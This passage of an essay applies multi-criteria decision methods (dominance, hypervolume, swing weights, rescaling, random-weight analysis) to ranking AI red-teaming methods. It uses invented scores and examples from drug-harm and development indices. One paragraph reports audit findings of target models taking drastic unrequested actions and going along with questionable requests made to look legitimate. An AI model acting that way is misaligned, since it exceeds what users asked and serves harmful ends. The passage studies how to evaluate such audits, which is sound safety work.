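Setting a tolerance requires the kind of trade-off that plain dominance avoids. In the invented table, a tolerance of 0.10 in every column means treating differences of ten risk cells and of a tenth of all realism pairings as negligible. The evaluator must justify both judgements, and a different tolerance can change the result. For example, method A epsilon-dominates method E when ε is 0.06 but not when it is 0.05.

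Losses smaller than ε can also add up to one larger than ε. When ε is 0.10, A epsilon-dominates E because its realism is only 0.06 lower than E's. E epsilon-dominates B because it trails B by only 0.05 on coverage and 0.09 on realism. But A doesn't epsilon-dominate B, because its realism is 0.15 lower than B's. Epsilon-dominance isn't transitive, so it can't always be turned into a ranking.

Hypervolume produces a number instead. The evaluator picks a reference point, which is a set of low scores, and measures how far a method extends beyond it. For a single method with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ and a reference point (r₁, r₂, r₃):

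Hypervolume = (s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂) × (s₃ − r₃)

If any score is at or below its reference value, the hypervolume is zero. When all three reference values are zero, the hypervolume is the product of the scores. The table shows the hypervolumes in thousandths for four reference points. It leaves out D, which can never come first because A always does at least as well.

| Reference point (coverage, diversity, realism) | A | B | C | E | First |
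|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 50.4 | 39.6 | C |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.1 | A |
| 0, 0, 0.10 | 0 | 27.0 | 22.4 | 14.9 | B |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.08 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | E |

Hypervolume never ranks a dominated method above one that dominates it, but each of the four undominated methods comes first for some reference point. This would happen with any scores, not just the invented ones, because the evaluator can set the reference point just below an undominated method's scores. Every method with different scores then falls below the reference point on at least one criterion and gets zero.

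### When a dominated method is worth running

If an evaluator can run two methods, the best pair may include a dominated one. Suppose D fills 50 risk cells, including 15 of the 20 that A misses. Together, A and D fill 95 cells. If all 60 of B's cells are among the 80 that A fills, adding B to A fills no new cells, even though B is undominated and D is dominated.

The coverage scores don't show this because they count cells without identifying them. If each cell were a separate criterion, A would no longer dominate D, because D succeeds in 15 cells where A fails. Using 100 criteria to rank single methods would leave almost every pair unranked, but an evaluator choosing a set of methods needs to know which cells each one covers.

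Lin and colleagues study this as a problem in its own right. They look for a small set of solutions that together serve a very large number of objectives, and they judge the set on each objective by its best member. In red teaming, each cell can be an objective, with a score of 1 if the method finds a failure there and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set S of methods is then:

Score(S) = Σ (best score of any method in S), over all cells

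A set's score is the number of cells that at least one of its methods fills. A and D together score 95, while A and B score 80. Choosing a set of one method is the familiar problem of finding a single compromise. Choosing a larger set differs from ranking single methods, because the top two methods in a ranking may not be the best pair.

The evaluator should also compare D with a longer run of A. If A's successes fall at random across the cells, doubling them would raise the expected number of filled cells from 80 to about 96, which is slightly better than adding D. D is more useful if A keeps missing the same cells because its technique doesn't work there. The evaluator could tell these cases apart from a list of the cells filled in each repeated run, but not from published coverage percentages.

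Ahlqvist and colleagues found signs that different audits uncover different failures. With GPT-5.5, 13 transcripts from standard audits scored high for drastic actions nobody had requested, compared with 5 from refined audits. With Sonnet 4.6, refinement raised the number of transcripts that scored high for going along with questionable requests or views made to look legitimate from 4 to 19. An evaluator who ran only one kind of audit could miss much of what the other finds.

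Running two methods side by side fills at least as many cells as the better one fills alone, but merging them into a single method may fill fewer. Ahlqvist and colleagues also combined refinement with DISH, which runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code. On 24 coding scenarios, the combination was more realistic than either technique alone for all five targets. But when they re-created tasks from real coding sessions, it didn't consistently beat the better of the two.

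## What does a weighted score assume?

Pareto dominance leaves A, B, C and E unranked against one another. An evaluator who needs a complete order can instead combine each method's three scores into one number. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the discipline of structuring choices in which several criteria matter, the usual formula is the additive model:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

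Here xᵢ is the score of method x on criterion i. The value function vᵢ converts that score into the value the evaluator places on it, and the weight wᵢ converts the value into a unit that all the criteria share.

The simplest value function is a straight line, which makes equal differences in a score equally valuable. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for the UK government, illustrates this with a family choosing a toaster. On a straight line, paying £25 instead of £20 is as unwelcome as paying £30 instead of £25. For coverage, going from 40 risk cells to 50 is worth as much as going from 70 to 80. An evaluator who disagrees can use a curve instead.

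### When can values be added?

An evaluator can add values only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent: when two methods have the same scores on some criteria, the level of those shared scores doesn't affect which method the evaluator prefers. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, if at least three criteria matter, this condition is also enough for an additive model, provided that preferences are complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, brought the condition into practical decision analysis.

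The condition is necessary because if two methods have the same realism, the same realism term appears in both totals and cancels out when we compare them. The trade-off between coverage and diversity must therefore be the same at every level of realism.

This assumption is doubtful for red teaming. Suppose one method scores 0.60 on coverage and 0.30 on diversity, and another scores 0.50 and 0.70. If both have a realism of 0.25, an evaluator may prefer the second, because its varied findings suggest many ways the target could fail in real use. If both have a realism of 0.01, the same evaluator may prefer the first. Its ten additional risk cells with a confirmed failure still give the developer something to fix, but variety among tests that almost never pass as real is weak evidence about deployment. No weighted score can reproduce both preferences, whatever its weights and value functions.

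Low realism may make coverage less valuable too, which would leave the trade-off between coverage and diversity unchanged. But the condition would then fail for coverage and realism, because the trade-off between them would depend on diversity. Suppose a method's value is realism × (coverage + diversity). Method A has a coverage of 0.80 and a realism of 0.10, and method B has 0.40 and 0.15. If both have a diversity of 0.10, A is better, by 0.090 to 0.075. If both have a diversity of 0.70, B is better, by 0.165 to 0.150.

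The condition is about preferences, so correlated scores don't violate it. In an example from *Multi-criteria analysis*, cars with nicer interiors usually cost more, but most buyers can judge an interior without knowing the price. Coverage and diversity scores can likewise rise together and still be added, as long as they don't count the same thing twice. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), more recent UK government guidance, also calls for criteria with no causal link between them, which is more than the additive model needs.

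Independence can fail in one direction and hold in the other. Most diners choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but they choose a wine to suit the dish. In a workshop, the warning sign is a participant who can't score one criterion without first asking about another.

The simplest remedy in *Multi-criteria analysis* is to reject any option that does so badly on one criterion that nothing could make up for it, which may restore independence among the rest. If it doesn't, the evaluator can multiply some of the scores. Someone who thinks diversity matters only to the extent that tests resemble real use might rank methods by coverage + 4 × diversity × realism. In the invented table, this gives A 1.00, C 0.904, B 0.900, E 0.838 and D 0.580. Choosing 4 is still a judgement about how many risk cells realistic diversity is worth.

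Redefining the criteria can also help. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) compares language models for AI agents, where energy use and reliability interact because an agent has to repeat a failed task. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time, compared with 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the less reliable model used a tenth of the energy per call, it would use about a quarter as much per completed 20-step task, but more than the more reliable model per completed 60-step task.

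Siraj and Barbati therefore measure energy, cost and time per completed task. They remove dominated models and use weights only if more than one model remains. In red teaming, an evaluator could similarly replace cost per attempt and success rate with cost per confirmed failure.

### Weights are exchange rates

In an additive model, a weight is part of an exchange rate between units, though people naturally read it as the importance of a criterion. An evaluator who gives equal weights to the raw scores in the invented table treats covering one more risk cell in a hundred as worth exactly as much as having the test judged more real in one more pairing in a hundred.

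That rate depends on how much the options differ as well as on how important each criterion is. Safety matters a great deal to someone buying a family car, but *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* points out that it should get a low weight if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe. The father in the toaster example cared most about even toasting. His daughter noted that all the shortlisted toasters did well on it, so the family gave 15 of 100 points to evenness and 30 to the £12 difference in price.

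Swing weighting brings the range of scores into the question. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes it as the method that most MCDA practitioners now use, and sets out a procedure for groups:

1. For each criterion, the group notes the worst and best scores among the options. The change from worst to best is the swing.
2. The group chooses the swing it values most and gives it 100 points.
3. For each other criterion, participants privately write down how its swing compares. A swing worth half as much gets 50 points.
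4. The group looks at the spread of answers, and those who gave the highest and lowest explain their reasons.
5. The decision-maker, or a few participants with a broad view of the problem, settle the points.

Dividing each criterion's points by the total gives the weights. For the five invented methods, a group might decide as follows.

| Criterion | Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.40 to 0.80 | 100 | 0.50 |
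| Realism | 0.08 to 0.25 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Diversity | 0.25 to 0.70 | 40 | 0.20 |

If each scale is linear, from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, A comes first with 0.646, followed by B with 0.572, E with 0.418, C with 0.376 and D with 0.125. The group can check its weights by looking at the trades they imply. With these weights, winning five more realism pairings in a hundred adds about as much to the score as covering seven more risk cells. If the group would refuse that trade, it should change the weights.

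### Ranking drugs by harm

*Drug harms in the UK* by Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) is a well-known study that used swing weighting. An earlier study led by David Nutt had averaged nine ratings of each drug, and critics objected that it weighted them all equally. For the 2010 study, experts met for a day to score 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. Lawrence Phillips also co-wrote the UK government manual.

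On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and 0 meant no harm. To set the weights, the experts compared the swings from 0 to 100 on different criteria, considering how large each difference in harm was and how much they cared about it. Among physical harms to users, they judged that drug-related mortality, which includes deaths from lung cancer, HIV and road accidents, had the largest swing, and gave it 100 points. They gave 80 to drug-specific mortality, which measures how lethal the drug itself is. After the experts compared all the groups of criteria and scaled the weights to add up to 100, the two mortality criteria had weights of 6.4 and 5.1. Economic cost had the largest weight, at 12.8.

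The table shows the three drugs with the highest totals.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol ranked first because of its harm to others, but Nutt and colleagues found that only large changes to the weights would move it from first place.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that the criteria for ranking drug harms are not preferentially independent. People depend on water but it does them no harm, and arsenic is deadly but has no appeal, so neither is much of a concern. A drug that harms people and also keeps them using it is a serious problem. Dependence should therefore count for more when the drug does more harm. Similarly, diversity in red-teaming matters more when the tests resemble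 real use.

Caulkins and colleagues also objected that the study measured harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for society as a whole. Tobacco, with 8.5 million smokers in the UK, scored 26, while the drug GHB, with about 50,000 users, scored 19. A red-teaming table can mix units in the same way. Longer runs tend to raise coverage, which counts everything a method finds in a run, but not realism, which is an average per test.

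They also objected to scientists choosing the weights. The 80 points for drug-specific mortality are a judgement about how much two kinds of harm matter, and scientists have no special authority to make it on the public's behalf. They recommended giving policy makers a matrix instead, with a row for each drug and a column for each kind of harm.

Nutt replied that drawbacks are no reason to abandon a method, especially if nobody has proposed an alternative. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (Dubljević, 2018) reports this reply and endorses it. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about water and arsenic, and the critics had proposed an alternative, a matrix. A matrix doesn't produce a ranking, though, so anyone choosing between its rows must still weigh the columns, perhaps without saying how.

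Later panels reached similar results. In *European rating of drug harms* (2015), 40 experts gave alcohol 72, heroin 55 and crack 50. In *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (Broman, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 17 experts in the United States put fentanyl first with 90 and alcohol fifth with 73. The American and British totals correlated at 0.87 for drugs in both studies.

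This agreement is weaker support for the method than it looks, because the panels used largely the same criteria and Phillips helped run both the British and American exercises. The experts could also share values that other people reject. Broman and colleagues write that "data cannot provide weights" and suggest asking different groups of the public for their own weights.

The panels may not have scored the same thing. Phillips told the American experts that earlier panels had considered the number of people affected when scoring harm to users. But the 2010 paper mentions the number of users only in connection with harm to others. If experts disagree about what a scale measures, they can't sensibly compare a swing on it with a swing on another scale.

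### Weights for choosing language models

Recent work on choosing language models uses quicker ways to set weights. Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum in *HugSelect* to rank models from a database of 71,274. They chose this rule because users can see what each criterion contributes and adjust their priorities without answering a long series of questions. But unless users also consider how much the models differ, they are likely to state importance rather than an exchange rate. Tests of HugSelect compared its recommendations with the models chosen in published studies, so they can't show whether the weights reflected what a particular user would give up.

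Siraj and Barbati describe a 2026 study by Nowak that used experts' weights to choose whether to send each business prompt to a cheaper or a stronger model. Over 500 prompts, 94.4% of responses were good enough, compared with 94.6% when every prompt went to the stronger model, and the cost was 37.4% lower. This shows that a weighted score can be useful, but not that those weights were better than others.

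*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) compares 15 ranking schemes for embedding models. Some use equal weights, and the rest calculate weights from the table of scores. The calculated weights can reflect how much the columns vary or overlap, but not how much anyone cares about the differences, which the table doesn't record.

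### How rescaling changes the order

Many evaluators rescale the columns before adding them. Min-max scaling gives the worst method in each column 0 and the best 1, and places the others in between:

Scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

This removes the original units, so a realism score written as a percentage gives the same result as one written as a fraction. But it only replaces the old exchange rates with new ones, which depend on the range of each column. The table shows the totals with equal weights under four ways of scaling. Its last two columns show how many risk cells a gain of 0.01 in diversity or realism is worth.

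| Scaling | A | B | C | E | Diversity +0.01 | Realism +0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.467 | 0.383 | 0.427 | 0.387 | 1.00 cell | 1.00 cell |
| Min-max over A, B, C and E | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.383 | 1.00 cell | 2.67 cells |
| Min-max over all five | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.529 | 0.430 | 0.89 cells | 2.35 cells |
| Fixed scales | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.487 | 0.440 | 1.00 cell | 2.00 cells |

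With min-max scaling, C ranks first among A, B, C and E. When the evaluator adds D, C falls to third, behind A and B. D scores only 0.083 and cannot win, since A beats it on every criterion.

Adding D changes the order because D has the lowest diversity and realism. This widens the diversity range from 0.40 to 0.45 and the realism range from 0.15 to 0.17, so the same gain on either criterion becomes a smaller share of its range. The coverage range stays the same because C still has the lowest coverage. Before dividing by three, A's lead over C in coverage is worth 1.00 point. C's leads over A in diversity and realism are worth a total of 1.03 points without D but 0.92 with it, so A moves ahead of C.

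The same kind of rank reversal occurs in Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). For each criterion, users compare options in pairs and judge how many times better one is than the other. In the conventional version, they turn these judgements into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion, then take a weighted sum. Belton and Gear (1983) reported in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding an option could reverse the order of others. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call this the best-known drawback of the process.

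Even adding a copy of an existing option can change the ranking, as *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) recounts. Suppose an evaluator compares only A, B and C, divides each score by its column total and uses equal weights. C wins with 0.343, ahead of B with 0.335 and A with 0.322. If someone then submits C again under another name, B wins with 0.254, while C and its copy get 0.251 each and A gets 0.244. The copy raises the column total by 47% for diversity and 22% for coverage, so the divided scores shrink most on diversity, where C is strongest. A slight variant of an existing red-teaming method could have the same effect.

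Defenders of the AHP reply that a new option should sometimes change the order, for instance when an option is valued partly for being rare. An evaluator assembling a set of methods might care less about C once the set includes a copy of it. But that is a reason to choose the set as a whole, and it doesn't explain why B should now outrank C as a single method.

*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* recommends adjusting the weights when the scaling changes. D widens the range of diversity from 0.40 to 0.45, so the evaluator should multiply the weight on diversity by 0.45/0.40, and likewise the weight on realism by 0.17/0.15. With both adjustments, C returns to first place, with A and B tied behind it.

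*Multi-criteria analysis* describes a simpler solution, which is to keep the old scales and let new options score below 0 or above the maximum. On the min-max scales for A, B, C and E, D's total is about −0.003 and the other totals stay the same.

Fixed scales avoid the problem. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests setting the bottom at the lowest acceptable score and the top at the highest feasible one. The last row of the table uses 0 to 1 for coverage and diversity. For realism it uses 0 to 0.5, because a test that no one could distinguish from real use would win half of its pairings. A sixth method can't change these totals. But the endpoints affect the exchange rates, so an evaluator should set swing weights for the fixed scales instead of assuming that equal weights are fair.

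### Why E never comes first

E is undominated, but it can't win under any positive weights if the value functions are straight lines. A, B and C average 0.60 on coverage, 0.50 on diversity and 0.177 on realism, while E has 0.55, 0.45 and 0.16. Their average therefore gets a higher weighted score than E whatever the weights are. Since A, B and C can't all score below their average, at least one of them must beat E.

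An evaluator can't run the average of three methods as a single method. They could split the testing time between A, B and C, but the combined results might not equal the average of the separate scores, because the methods may find the same failures. E still loses under every weighting, even though no available method matches it on all three criteria.

E can come first if the value functions are curved. Suppose an evaluator is satisfied with 0.55 for coverage, 0.45 for diversity and 0.16 for realism, and sees almost no benefit in higher scores. E reaches all three levels, while A falls short on realism, B on diversity and C on coverage. E comes first if the weights are equal and value rises in a straight line from zero to each level, then stays almost flat. An evaluator who uses a straight line over the whole range rules out E, so they need a reason to think that each further gain is worth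 as much as the last.

### The product rule

An evaluator can also multiply the scores:

P(x) = coverage × diversity × realism

Multiplying the original scores ranks the invented methods C, B, A, E, D, whatever unit each column uses, as the discussion of Arrow's theorem showed. Adding another method does not change their order either, as long as the evaluator still multiplies the original scores. Barzilai and Golany's *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices* shows that a multiplicative rule based on ratios between options avoids the reversals that Belton and Gear found in the AHP.

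The product rule favours balanced methods. A method that scores 0.5 on all three criteria has the same sum as one that scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but the first has a product of 0.125 and the second 0.045. Method A has the highest sum of raw scores in the invented table but ranks third by product because its realism is so low.

E doesn't benefit from this preference for balance. The geometric means of A, B and C's scores (the cube roots of their products) are 0.577 for coverage, 0.472 for diversity and 0.165 for realism, each higher than E's score on that criterion. E therefore can't win even if the evaluator weights the criteria differently by raising each score to a positive power.

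The product rule implies an exchange rate between coverage and realism for each method, even if the evaluator never chooses one. For small changes, the rate is the method's coverage divided by its realism. A gain of 0.01 in realism is therefore worth about eight risk cells for A, 2.4 for B and about 2.2 for C. An evaluator who would give up only three cells for that gain in A's realism should not use the product rule.

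The rule also needs a true zero, a score that means none of the quality is present. Coverage has one, because a method can fill no cells, but a 1-to-10 rating of how often the target voices suspicion that it is being tested does not. Suppose one method has a rating of 9 and a coverage of 0.8, and another has a rating of 8 and a coverage of 0.5. Lower ratings are better, so an evaluator might subtract them from 10 and multiply by coverage, which puts the second method ahead by 1.0 to 0.8. Subtracting them from 11 instead puts the first ahead by 1.6 to 1.5, even though the methods and the suspicion they arouse are the same.

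Even with a true zero, a method whose tests never pass as real would get a product of zero, however many confirmed failures it found. An evaluator who thinks such failures are worth something can't accept that result.

Multiplying everything doesn't solve the problem of preferential independence either. Taking logarithms of positive scores turns the product into a sum:

ln P(x) = ln(coverage) + ln(diversity) + ln(realism)

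The product rule is an additive model with logarithmic value functions, so the realism term still cancels out when two methods have the same positive realism. The rule therefore can't represent an evaluator who would give up coverage for diversity when tests are realistic but not when they are unrealistic. The mixed formula, coverage + 4 × diversity × realism, can represent that preference.

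## What do composite indices show about sensitivity to weights?

Public bodies were ranking countries and universities with composite indices long before anyone compared red-teaming methods. A composite index combines several indicators into a single published number, and these indices are the longest record of how weighted scores behave. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income and has been published by the United Nations Development Programme since 1990. The programme added the three scores until 2010 and has multiplied them since, so it has used both rules described in the previous section.

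### Stated weight and actual influence

Readers of an index usually take an indicator's weight as its share of influence over the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, checked whether it is. They asked how much less the index would vary, on average, if one indicator were the same for every country:

Sᵢ = Var(E(y | xᵢ)) / Var(y)

Here y is the index, xᵢ is the indicator, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average index value among countries with a given score on it. If Sᵢ is 0.8, holding the indicator constant would remove 80% of the index's variance. When the relationship is a straight line, Sᵢ is the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

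Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the measure with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78, and teaching and administration 0.016 each. Giving all three the same variance doesn't guarantee equal influence either. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other but are uncorrelated with publications, they each have an influence of 0.66, and publications 0.23.

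The table compares stated weights with actual influence in the 2009 HDI and the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement. It shows each indicator's influence as a share of the total for its index, so that the columns are comparable.

| Indicator | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| HDI: life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| HDI: adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.24 |
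| HDI: school enrolment | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| HDI: income per person | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Universities: survey of academics | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Universities: survey of employers | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Universities: teacher-student ratio | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Universities: citations per academic | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Universities: international staff | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Universities: international students | 0.05 | 0.07 |

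In the HDI, school enrolment had a third of the weight of income but almost the same influence. The four HDI indicators are so strongly correlated (0.70 to 0.81) that a country's enrolment is a good predictor of its other scores. The university indicators have an average correlation of only 0.24, and the teacher-student ratio, which was meant to measure teaching, had less than half the influence its stated weight implied.

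A component's stated weight sometimes matches its influence on the index. In the 2010 HDI, the three components had equal weights and influences of 0.84 to 0.90. But weight and influence can differ widely when indicators conflict. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, while fixing the other would have removed less than a tenth.

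Adjusting the weights often can't make a component's actual importance match its stated importance. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the stated importance. In four cases, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing better on that component.

In the invented table, equal weights on the raw scores also give the three criteria unequal influence on the total. The squared correlation with the total is 0.52 for diversity, 0.21 for coverage and only 0.06 for realism, although five methods are too few to generalize from. Realism has little influence mainly because its scores vary so little.

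The weights can still be right, because they set exchange rates between criteria, while each criterion's influence depends on which methods are in the table. Paruolo and colleagues' measure therefore helps readers avoid mistaking weights for importance, but equal influence is a poor target for someone setting weights.

### The price of a year of life

The 2010 change to the HDI shows how a formula can set exchange rates that nobody chose. The new version takes the cube root of a product:

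HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Each component of the index runs from 0 to 1. The health score depends on life expectancy and the income score rises with the logarithm of income, so the index implies how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated this amount for each country. It was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's score would therefore rise under a policy that cut life expectancy by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person.

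The old formula also valued a year of life more in richer countries, in proportion to income. With the same scales, the new formula changes that value as follows:

New value of a year = old value × (income score / health score)

The richest country had 460 times the income of the poorest, Zimbabwe, but the new index valued a year of life in the richest country more than 17,000 times as highly. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the ratio in brackets, because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the bottom of the scale and its income score was therefore close to zero. Ravallion found that multiplying instead of adding lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

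Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, defended the new formula on behalf of the office that produces the index. The old formula let income make up for any shortfall in health at a constant rate, which critics had long attacked. Rodríguez also argued that the HDI measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be), not welfare. On this view, the large differences between countries show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, and they should not be read as the value of a life. The new formula also had a small practical effect, lowering Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

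In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that this defence is inconsistent, because Rodríguez objected to the constant trade-offs in the old index while denying that the trade-offs in the new one mattered. Ravallion agreed that constant trade-offs were a flaw, but argued that another formula could remove them without valuing longevity so little in poor countries.

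Fleurbaey (2018) takes the trade-offs more seriously in a later defence, *On Human Development Indicators*. People would rather live an extra year in good conditions than in bad ones, so that year should add more to a country's score where income and education are higher. Helping people in poor countries can still be more urgent, but that judgement belongs in a separate assessment of the whole world that gives priority to countries with low scores. Fleurbaey acknowledges that the Human Development Report doesn't provide one.

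This is a good reason for the value of a year to rise with living standards, but it doesn't justify a ratio of 17,000. That ratio depends heavily on where the income scale starts. Fleurbaey accepts that results near zero need either a strong argument for the zero point or a check that other choices give similar results. The product rule for red-teaming methods needs the same check when a score is close to zero.

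### The most favourable weights

The Better Life Index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scores countries on 11 aspects of life, such as housing, health and safety, and visitors to its website give each aspect a weight from 0 to 5. In *Rank-optimal weighting*, Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016) searched, for each country, for the set of weights that would rank it as high as possible when applied to all countries.

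In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first, compared with 17 in 2013. The table shows how far some countries could rise.

| Country | Rank with equal weights | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12 | 1 |
| Spain | 21 | 1 |
| Poland | 26 | 1 |
| Austria | 16 | 2 |
| Mexico | 35 | 7 |
| Chile | 34 | 21 |

Mexico could rise much further than Chile because its scores were more uneven. It was weak in most aspects but fairly strong in life satisfaction, while Chile was relatively weak in all of them. Most countries reached their best rank only with extreme weights. On average, only about three of the 11 aspects had a weight above zero, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good life has many aspects. Lorenz and colleagues suggest setting a minimum weight for every aspect.

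A developer promoting a red-teaming method could do the same search. In the invented table, A, B and C can each come first. E can reach second place, for example with weights of 0.70 on coverage, 0.28 on diversity and 0.02 on realism. D can't rise above fourth. C gains the most from choosing weights freely, since it comes first if diversity has all the weight and last if coverage does.

### Drawing weights at random

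The best possible rank doesn't show whether a method needs very unusual weights to reach it. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) addresses this by trying many sets of weights:

1. The evaluator decides which weights to allow and how likely each set is. With no information about priorities, a common choice is to treat all of them as equally likely.
2. A computer draws a set of weights, calculates each method's total and ranks the methods.
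3. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. The evaluator records how often each method takes each rank (its rank acceptability) and how often each method beats each other one (the pairwise winning index).

With only three criteria, geometry gives the exact shares without a simulation. The table shows them for the raw scores, assuming that every set of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
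|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 36% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 12% | 35% | 8% | 45% | 0% |
| C | 38% | 25% | 6% | 23% | 9% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| E | 0% | 4% | 83% | 13% | 0% |

A and B can each rank anywhere from first to fourth, but A ranks in the top two in 86% of draws and B in only 47%. SMAA also computes the average weights over the draws in which a method ranks first. For B, these are 0.18 on coverage, 0.08 on diversity and 0.74 on realism, so B suits an evaluator who cares mainly about realism.

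Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, applied SMAA to the Global AI Index, in which the news organisation Tortoise Media ranked 62 countries on seven criteria. Moving just 0.01 of the published weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places. Campello and colleagues then drew the weights at random and ranked the countries by which of each pair scored higher in more of the draws. The United States and China stayed first and second, while the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh.

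Their new ranking disagreed with a typical random-weight ranking on about 10% of pairs, compared with about 25% for Tortoise's ranking. They call the new ranking more robust, but they built it from the same kind of random draws, so it was bound to do well on this test. The comparison can't show that those draws represent anyone's priorities better than Tortoise's weights do.

#### Why random weights are not neutral

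The result of drawing weights at random depends on the units of the scores, so random weights still involve a value judgement. After min-max scaling over A, B, C and E, each of A, B and C comes first in about a third of draws. If the evaluator keeps the raw scores but writes realism as a percentage, B comes first in 95% of draws, because changing the scale of one criterion changes its exchange rates with the others.

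How the weights are drawn also affects how often each method comes first. Campello and colleagues drew each weight independently between 0 and 1. With the raw scores, this approach puts A first in 62% of draws, C in 33% and B in 6%. The shares change because independent draws less often give one criterion nearly all the weight. A minimum weight has a stronger effect. If every criterion must have at least 0.20, A comes first in about 73% of draws, C in 26% and B in less than 1%.

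*Robust Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons* treats each set of weights as a voter and the whole range of weights as an electorate. On this reading, A's 50% is its share of the vote in an electorate that the evaluator chose, not the probability that A is the best method. An evaluator who knows that realism matters most has no reason to include weights that ignore it.

If each draw of weights counts as a vote, the majority preferences can form a cycle. With the same min-max scaling, A beats B in 56% of draws, B beats C in 55%, and C beats A in 57%. Counting pairwise wins therefore gives no ranking of the three unless the evaluator adds a rule for breaking cycles, as Campello and colleagues did.

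### Rank intervals in an AI index

Another remedy is to publish a range of ranks for each option. The 2026 edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues) does this for 135 countries. It gives a weight of 0.6 to government policy on AI, 0.1 to the involvement of civil society organisations, and 0.3 to enabling conditions such as the rule of law.

An independent pre-audit compared 47 ways of calculating the ranking. Forty-two of these combined seven ways of scaling the indicators, three sets of weights (published, equal and random) and two types of average (arithmetic and geometric). The other five used only the order of the countries. Among the models with linear scaling, 32.6% of countries moved by five places or fewer and 65.2% by ten or fewer.

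| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Afghanistan | 134 | 133–134 |

These intervals understate how much the method matters. They come from 15 models with linear scaling and arithmetic averages, after dropping each country's highest and lowest rank. They leave out geometric averages, which changed the ranking most in the pre-audit, especially with equal weights. Adeleke and colleagues say the narrower set of models is easier to interpret and closer to their own method. That is a fair reason if readers accept arithmetic averages, but someone who doubts that good policies can make up for a lack of public involvement needs the wider range that includes geometric averages.

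The low weight on civil society also partly reflects weak data, since Adeleke and colleagues expect to raise the weight as the data improve. Tortoise likewise gave less weight to incomplete indicators. This practice confuses how much a quality matters with how well it has been measured. An evaluator with few realism comparisons would do better to give realism the weight it deserves and report a wider margin of error for the realism scores.

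### Testing one pair at a time

An evaluator who has chosen weights may want to know how far those weights can change before a particular pair switches order. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) shows why this is worth checking, using two pairs of countries from the 2004 HDI. Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia scored higher than Sweden on all three components, so no weights could reverse their order. Ireland trailed Canada on one component, and shifting 0.05 of weight from education and 0.05 from income to health was enough to put Canada ahead.

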